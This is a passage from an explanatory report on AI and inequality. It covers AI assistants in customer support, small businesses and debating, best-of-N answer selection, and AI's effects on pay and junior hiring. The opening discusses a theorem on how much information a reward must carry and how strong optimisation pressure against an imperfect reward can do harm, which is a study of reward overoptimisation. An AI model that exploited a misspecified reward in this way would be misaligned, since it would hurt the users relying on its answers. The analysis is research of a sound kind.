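Here a is the chance that a capable system could bring about the easiest outcome if it aimed for it. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one with a success rate equal to the safety level and the other with a success rate close to the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. The number of acceptable outcomes the reward has to identify grows with 1/a, because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

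If the safety level is 0.5, the arbitrary goal is worth 0.01 and *a* is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, which is a small file of 0.3 megabytes. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare or each one is extraordinarily hard to reach. Marklund and colleagues argue that this is realistic, since describing a single long sequence of future events might take terabytes.

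The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. People's preferences violate this assumption, because someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most blackouts. An extension of the theorem allows groups of outcomes with identical value, but still assumes the groups are unrelated. The result is therefore a warning about what can happen, and its numbers do not estimate the risk from any existing system.

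They also prove that limited pressure can help. Under mild conditions, for any small amount of information, there is some reward and some strength of KL penalty that together do better than acting without information. Like the heavy-tail results, this result favours stopping early, but here going too far does much more harm.

### Who bears the failures

Gui and her co-authors measured the quality of answers, not their effects on people, so any conclusion about inequality between users is an inference from where the failures occurred.

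Suppose a service has five equal groups of users, each relying on a different task, and single answers are correct half the time on every task. Best-of-32 raises accuracy to 60% on four tasks but lowers it to 40% on programming. Average accuracy rises from 50% to 56%, but the standard deviation between users rises from zero to 8 points. If the service stops using best-of-32 for programming only, the average rises to 58% and the standard deviation falls to 4 points. If the service used best-of-32 on every task but each user divided their time equally among the five, all users would get 56% accuracy despite the failure on programming.

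An average can hide large losses in a few cases. Gui's team used half of the prompts to choose a limit on N for each pair of reward model and task, then tested it on the other half. Compared with always using 32 candidates, the limit improved accuracy by an average of 0.85 points across all 65 pairs, but by 9.2 points in the six failing pairs. As with training on average error, a developer who watches only the overall figure has little reason to look for the users affected by those failures.

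Within the affected group, the harm probably depends on whether users can check the answers. Someone who runs good tests on a polished but faulty program can discard it, while someone who judges it by appearance is likely to keep it. The losses would partly even out across users over the years if each new language model failed at a different task, but they would keep falling on the same people if programming remained the weak point.

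## AI tools at work and the gap between workers

An AI tool that suggests what to write or do can narrow the gap in workers' output by giving weaker workers methods they lacked. It can also widen the gap if only the stronger workers can tell good suggestions from bad. Experiments have found both results. They compare people who already have the work, so they leave out the gap between people with jobs and people whom employers stop hiring.

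### Customer-support agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who helped business customers with technical problems by chat. The agents' company introduced an AI assistant that gave them suggestions during conversations. Its developer had trained it on past conversations linked to measures of performance, so the suggestions reflected what successful agents tended to write.

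The company introduced the assistant in stages, which let the economists compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting for it. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed for everyone at once, such as a run of easy problems. It is weaker than a randomised trial, because the first agents to get the assistant might have been about to improve anyway.

Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Summarising the results, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports a 30% gain for less skilled and less experienced agents, and little effect for the others. Agents who had two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents who had more than six months' experience but no assistant. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

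The economists finished their first draft in April 2023, so the assistant they studied was far weaker than current systems. A company that introduced a current assistant might see quite different gains.

### Spreading the best agents' methods

Suppose three agents resolve 2, 2.6 and 3.2 problems an hour, and the assistant closes half the distance between each agent and the best one. They then resolve 2.6, 2.9 and 3.2. The weakest agent gains 30%, the middle one 12% and the best one nothing. The standard deviation halves, and the coefficient of variation falls from 0.19 to 0.08. The weaker agents move only part of the way towards the best one, whereas the rejected applicants in the earlier example became copies of admitted ones.

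The best agents have little to learn from suggestions based on their own past work. Reading the suggestions still takes attention, and they may accept a standard good answer instead of writing a better one. Either effect could explain the small fall in quality.

Comparing weak agents who have the assistant with equally weak agents who lack it avoids Secrist's mistake, but studies that sort workers by a noisy performance record still tend to understate how unevenly a tool affects them, whichever group gains more. For example, if each extra unit of true skill lowers the gain from the tool by 0.5, and the records have a reliability of 0.6, each extra unit of recorded performance lowers the expected gain by only 0.3.

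### Where the gap widened

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, giving a random selection of them access to a business assistant that used GPT-4. The average effect on revenue and profit was indistinguishable from zero, but the effect differed with how well a business had been doing beforehand. A later version of the paper reports that the stronger businesses gained just over 15%, while the weaker ones lost about 8%. If the stronger businesses had started with twice the profits of the weaker ones, they would have ended with 2.5 times as much.

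The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. They differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out.

The same advice can have opposite effects on different owners. Suppose a third of the assistant's suggestions would raise an owner's profit by 25% and the rest would lower it by 25%. On average, an owner who picks a suggestion at random loses about 8%, while one who picks a good suggestion 80% of the time gains 15%. If two-thirds of the suggestions were good, the owner who picks at random would gain about 8%, and the gap would shrink from 23 percentage points to 7.

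Roldán-Monés (2024), in *When GenAI increases inequality*, found a similar pattern in a university debating competition, where the more skilled students gained significantly more from ChatGPT than the less skilled. One of his questions had been whether ChatGPT would reduce inequality in debating skill. According to the trial's registration, *The impact of ChatGPT on policy debates*, he planned to recruit 120 business students for three rounds of one-to-one debates and give about half of them ChatGPT and a short training session. The other students could use only the ordinary internet.

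The planned trial of 120 students is too small to measure precisely how the gain from ChatGPT differs between more and less skilled students. If the students split evenly by skill and by access to ChatGPT, each of the four groups would have 30 members. The estimated difference in gains would then have a standard error of about 0.37 standard deviations on a single debate, and somewhat less when averaged over three rounds.

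### What could explain the split

| Setting | Help from AI | Outcome measured | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Suggestions based on the company's past conversations | Problems resolved per hour | Less skilled and less experienced agents |
| Kenyan businesses | General business advice | Revenue and profit | Businesses already doing well |
| Student debates | Help with preparation | Debating performance | More skilled students |

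The tasks differ in how often the same situation recurs. Many customers have similar problems, so an answer that worked for one will often work for another. Shopkeepers' circumstances vary more. A debater has to respond to an opponent on the spot, and prepared material may not fit.

The customer-support assistant also differed from the general models that the owners and students used, because it drew on evidence of what had worked in that company. A general model may give sound advice, but it has no record of which suggestions succeeded in a particular shop.

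The choice of outcome measure may also affect which workers appear to gain most. An agent who already resolves problems quickly has limited room to get faster, while profit has no comparable cap. Bad suggestions also do more harm in business. A support agent can reject a poor reply in seconds, but an owner may learn only after months of weak sales that a price cut was a mistake.

The Kenyan evidence suggests that judgement is the main explanation, because neither the owners' questions nor the advice they received accounted for the gap. This evidence is not conclusive, since the three studies differ in all these ways at once. An experiment that gave the same workers the same tool for both a repetitive task and an open-ended one would be more informative.

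A newer experiment suggests that the type of job does not by itself determine how AI affects the gap between workers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) tested AI assistance in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. The tool improved agents' interactions with customers but did not help them resolve more of the underlying problems, and it disrupted the work of the top performers. A gap can therefore narrow partly because the best workers do worse.

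### Agents that do whole tasks

In these experiments, the AI offered advice or wording and a person decided what to do with it. Newer AI agents can carry out long tasks by themselves, so the worker only sets the task and checks the result. Researchers have published very little on how the benefits of these agents vary with a worker's prior skill.

Suppose an agent completes a task correctly with probability c, and a worker finds and fixes its mistakes with probability d. The chance of a correct result is

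c + (1 − c)d.

| Agent correct | Careful worker, d = 0.9 | Weaker worker, d = 0.3 | Gap in success rates | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96% | 72% | 24 points | 7 to 1 |
| 90% | 99% | 93% | 6 points | 7 to 1 |

A better agent narrows the gap in success rates but leaves the ratio of failure rates unchanged. An employer that counts completed tasks would see the two workers as nearly equal. If each mistake were very costly, the employer would still have good reason to pay the careful worker more. The gap could also widen if workers use better agents for harder tasks, where mistakes are harder to spot.

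### Output, skill and pay

Danielle Li, one of the economists behind the customer-support study, told MIT Sloan that generative AI "seems to be able to decrease inequality in productivity". Productivity here means problems resolved per hour with the assistant switched on, which could rise even if the agents' skill without it stayed the same. But *Generative AI at Work* found evidence that agents learned from the assistant and that their English became more fluent, particularly among international agents. Some of the narrowing may therefore last if an agent moves to a company without the tool.

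Whether the pay gap narrows depends on how the company sets pay. If the three agents in the earlier example earn a fixed sum per problem, the spread of their pay falls as much as the spread of their output. If they all earn the same salary, their pay stays equal.

If the company instead gives a fixed bonus to the agent with the highest monthly figure, the bonus is as unequal as before, but luck has more influence on who wins it. Suppose chance adds a variance of 0.06 to the monthly figures. The assistant reduces the variance of the agents' true output from 0.24 to 0.06, so the reliability of the figures falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The bonuses would then even out more over time, as with a noisy yearly test.

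The assistant may also weaken the best agents' bargaining position. Without the assistant, a rival company would have to hire these agents to get their methods. Once a tool supplies those methods to everyone, employers have less reason to outbid one another for the agents who developed them.

Evidence on pay is limited. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records up to June 2026 and found little difference in base pay trends between jobs that AI could affect a lot and jobs it could affect only slightly. Base pay excludes bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, where performance pay would appear. Average pay in an occupation also doesn't show whether pay within it has become more equal.

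The main American labour survey could miss a widening of pay at the top because it censors earnings above a limit. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) reports that this affects 11.5% of observations in highly exposed occupations, compared with 0.7% in less exposed ones. If someone's pay rose from just above the limit to far above it, the survey would show no rise.

### People who are not hired

Suppose a company employs five experienced workers who each produce 3 units and five beginners who each produce 2, and pays them in proportion to output. An AI tool raises each beginner's output to 2.6. The company needs only about 25 units, so it now hires four beginners instead of five.

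| People counted | Coefficient of variation of pay |
|---|---|
| All ten, before the tool | 0.20 |
| The nine who have jobs, with the tool | 0.07 |
| All ten, if the beginner without a job earns nothing | 0.34 |

Inequality falls among the employed but rises in the whole group. If lower costs attracted enough new customers, the company might keep all five beginners or hire more, and then inequality would fall in both groups.

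Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could affect, and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

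Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell. A study of productivity among existing staff would not show this change.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate AI uses that replace a person's work from uses that assist it. Among people aged 22 to 25, a one-standard-deviation increase in use that replaces work was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. This association was weaker at older ages. Among workers over 40, use that assists work was associated with slightly faster employment growth.

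One possible reason is that language models are better at replacing knowledge from textbooks and written procedures than knowledge from experience. This is compatible with the customer-support study, even though the tool there passed experienced agents' methods to beginners. If a tool makes a beginner as productive as someone with six months' experience, a company may need fewer beginners.

Other data show the same direction of change but not always the same size. Using American government records, Tucker (2026) found in *You're (not) Hired* that employment of early-career workers fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, mainly because employers hired less. A large household survey shows a gap of only about 2 percentage points between the most and least exposed occupations from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 points in the payroll sample. The two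 sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, but the 19% shortfall is a poor guide to the whole economy.

These comparisons also don't prove that AI is the cause. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 percentage points to 9. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen treat the two figures as the ends of a range. The lower figure is the better estimate if something else harmed young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. If AI affects graduates because it can do the work their education prepared them for, the higher figure is better.

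### Remote work as an alternative

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that economists have blamed AI too soon for the fall in junior hiring. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Jobs highly exposed to AI also tend to be ones that people can do from home. When they account for remote work, the link between AI exposure and the fall in junior hiring becomes much weaker.

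Remote work could plausibly have this effect because new workers need supervision and learn by watching experienced colleagues. The timing also supports this explanation, as the Harvard economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find a smaller role for remote work, as accounting for it lowers their estimated gap only from 18 percentage points to 15. They also find slower growth for young workers in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they apply Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they can to the payroll data, AI exposure still predicts a fall in the junior share of new hires. The disagreement may therefore come from the data, or from how each study defines a junior worker,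 since Lambert and Schindler use the seniority of the role and the payroll study uses age.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also reply to the timing argument. Young people's employment in exposed jobs had boomed relative to other jobs during the pandemic, and by November 2022 it had only returned to its earlier relative level. It then kept falling for more than three years. They see the continued fall as a sign of a lasting change rather than the end of a boom.

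A lasting change need not be AI, though, because employment responds slowly to changes in hiring. If employers hire 100 people aged 22 every year and all of them stay until they turn 26, there are always 400 of these workers. If hiring then drops permanently to 80 a year, their number falls by 20 a year for four years, to 320, and stays there. A single change in 2022, such as a permanent move to remote work, could therefore produce a decline that continued until 2026. If the gap keeps widening well beyond 2026, a cause that is still growing, such as the use of AI, becomes more likely.

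Remote work and AI may also reinforce each other. A company that has learned to divide office work into written tasks for people at home may find it easier to give some of those tasks to AI. In that case, researchers could not cleanly separate how much of the decline each one caused.

Evidence on pay suggests a smaller role for AI. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes research by the economist Joshua Mask. He found that new workers earn less in occupations suited to remote work, but he found no consistent negative effects in occupations exposed to AI.

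### Recent graduates

If employers hire fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, unemployment among recent graduates might rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise among Americans aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers because this group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year.

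Unemployment among young US graduates was 7.3%, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). The rate had been between 6.3% and 7.8% since 2022, and it had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one. This added almost two percentage points to the rate, but they still found no significant increase in 2026. They found some evidence that unemployment was related to the availability of remote work.

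A small effect could have gone undetected. In a simple random sample of 1,000 graduates, an unemployment rate of 7.3% has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points.

Their result is also compatible with a large fall in exposed jobs, because graduates can take other work. In November 2022, about 57% of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll sample worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. The 11% fall in those occupations removed about 6% of the age group's jobs, but growth in other occupations made up for most of the loss, and the group's total employment fell by 1.9%.

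The records do not show whether the same people moved from jobs more exposed to AI to less exposed ones. But exposed occupations pay more on average, so a graduate who settles for a less exposed job may earn less and miss the training a more exposed job would have provided. The unemployment rate would not capture either loss. To measure the loss, researchers would have to follow the earnings of each year's graduates, including those of 2027. Fairlie and Wu think AI could affect that class more if its use at work keeps growing.
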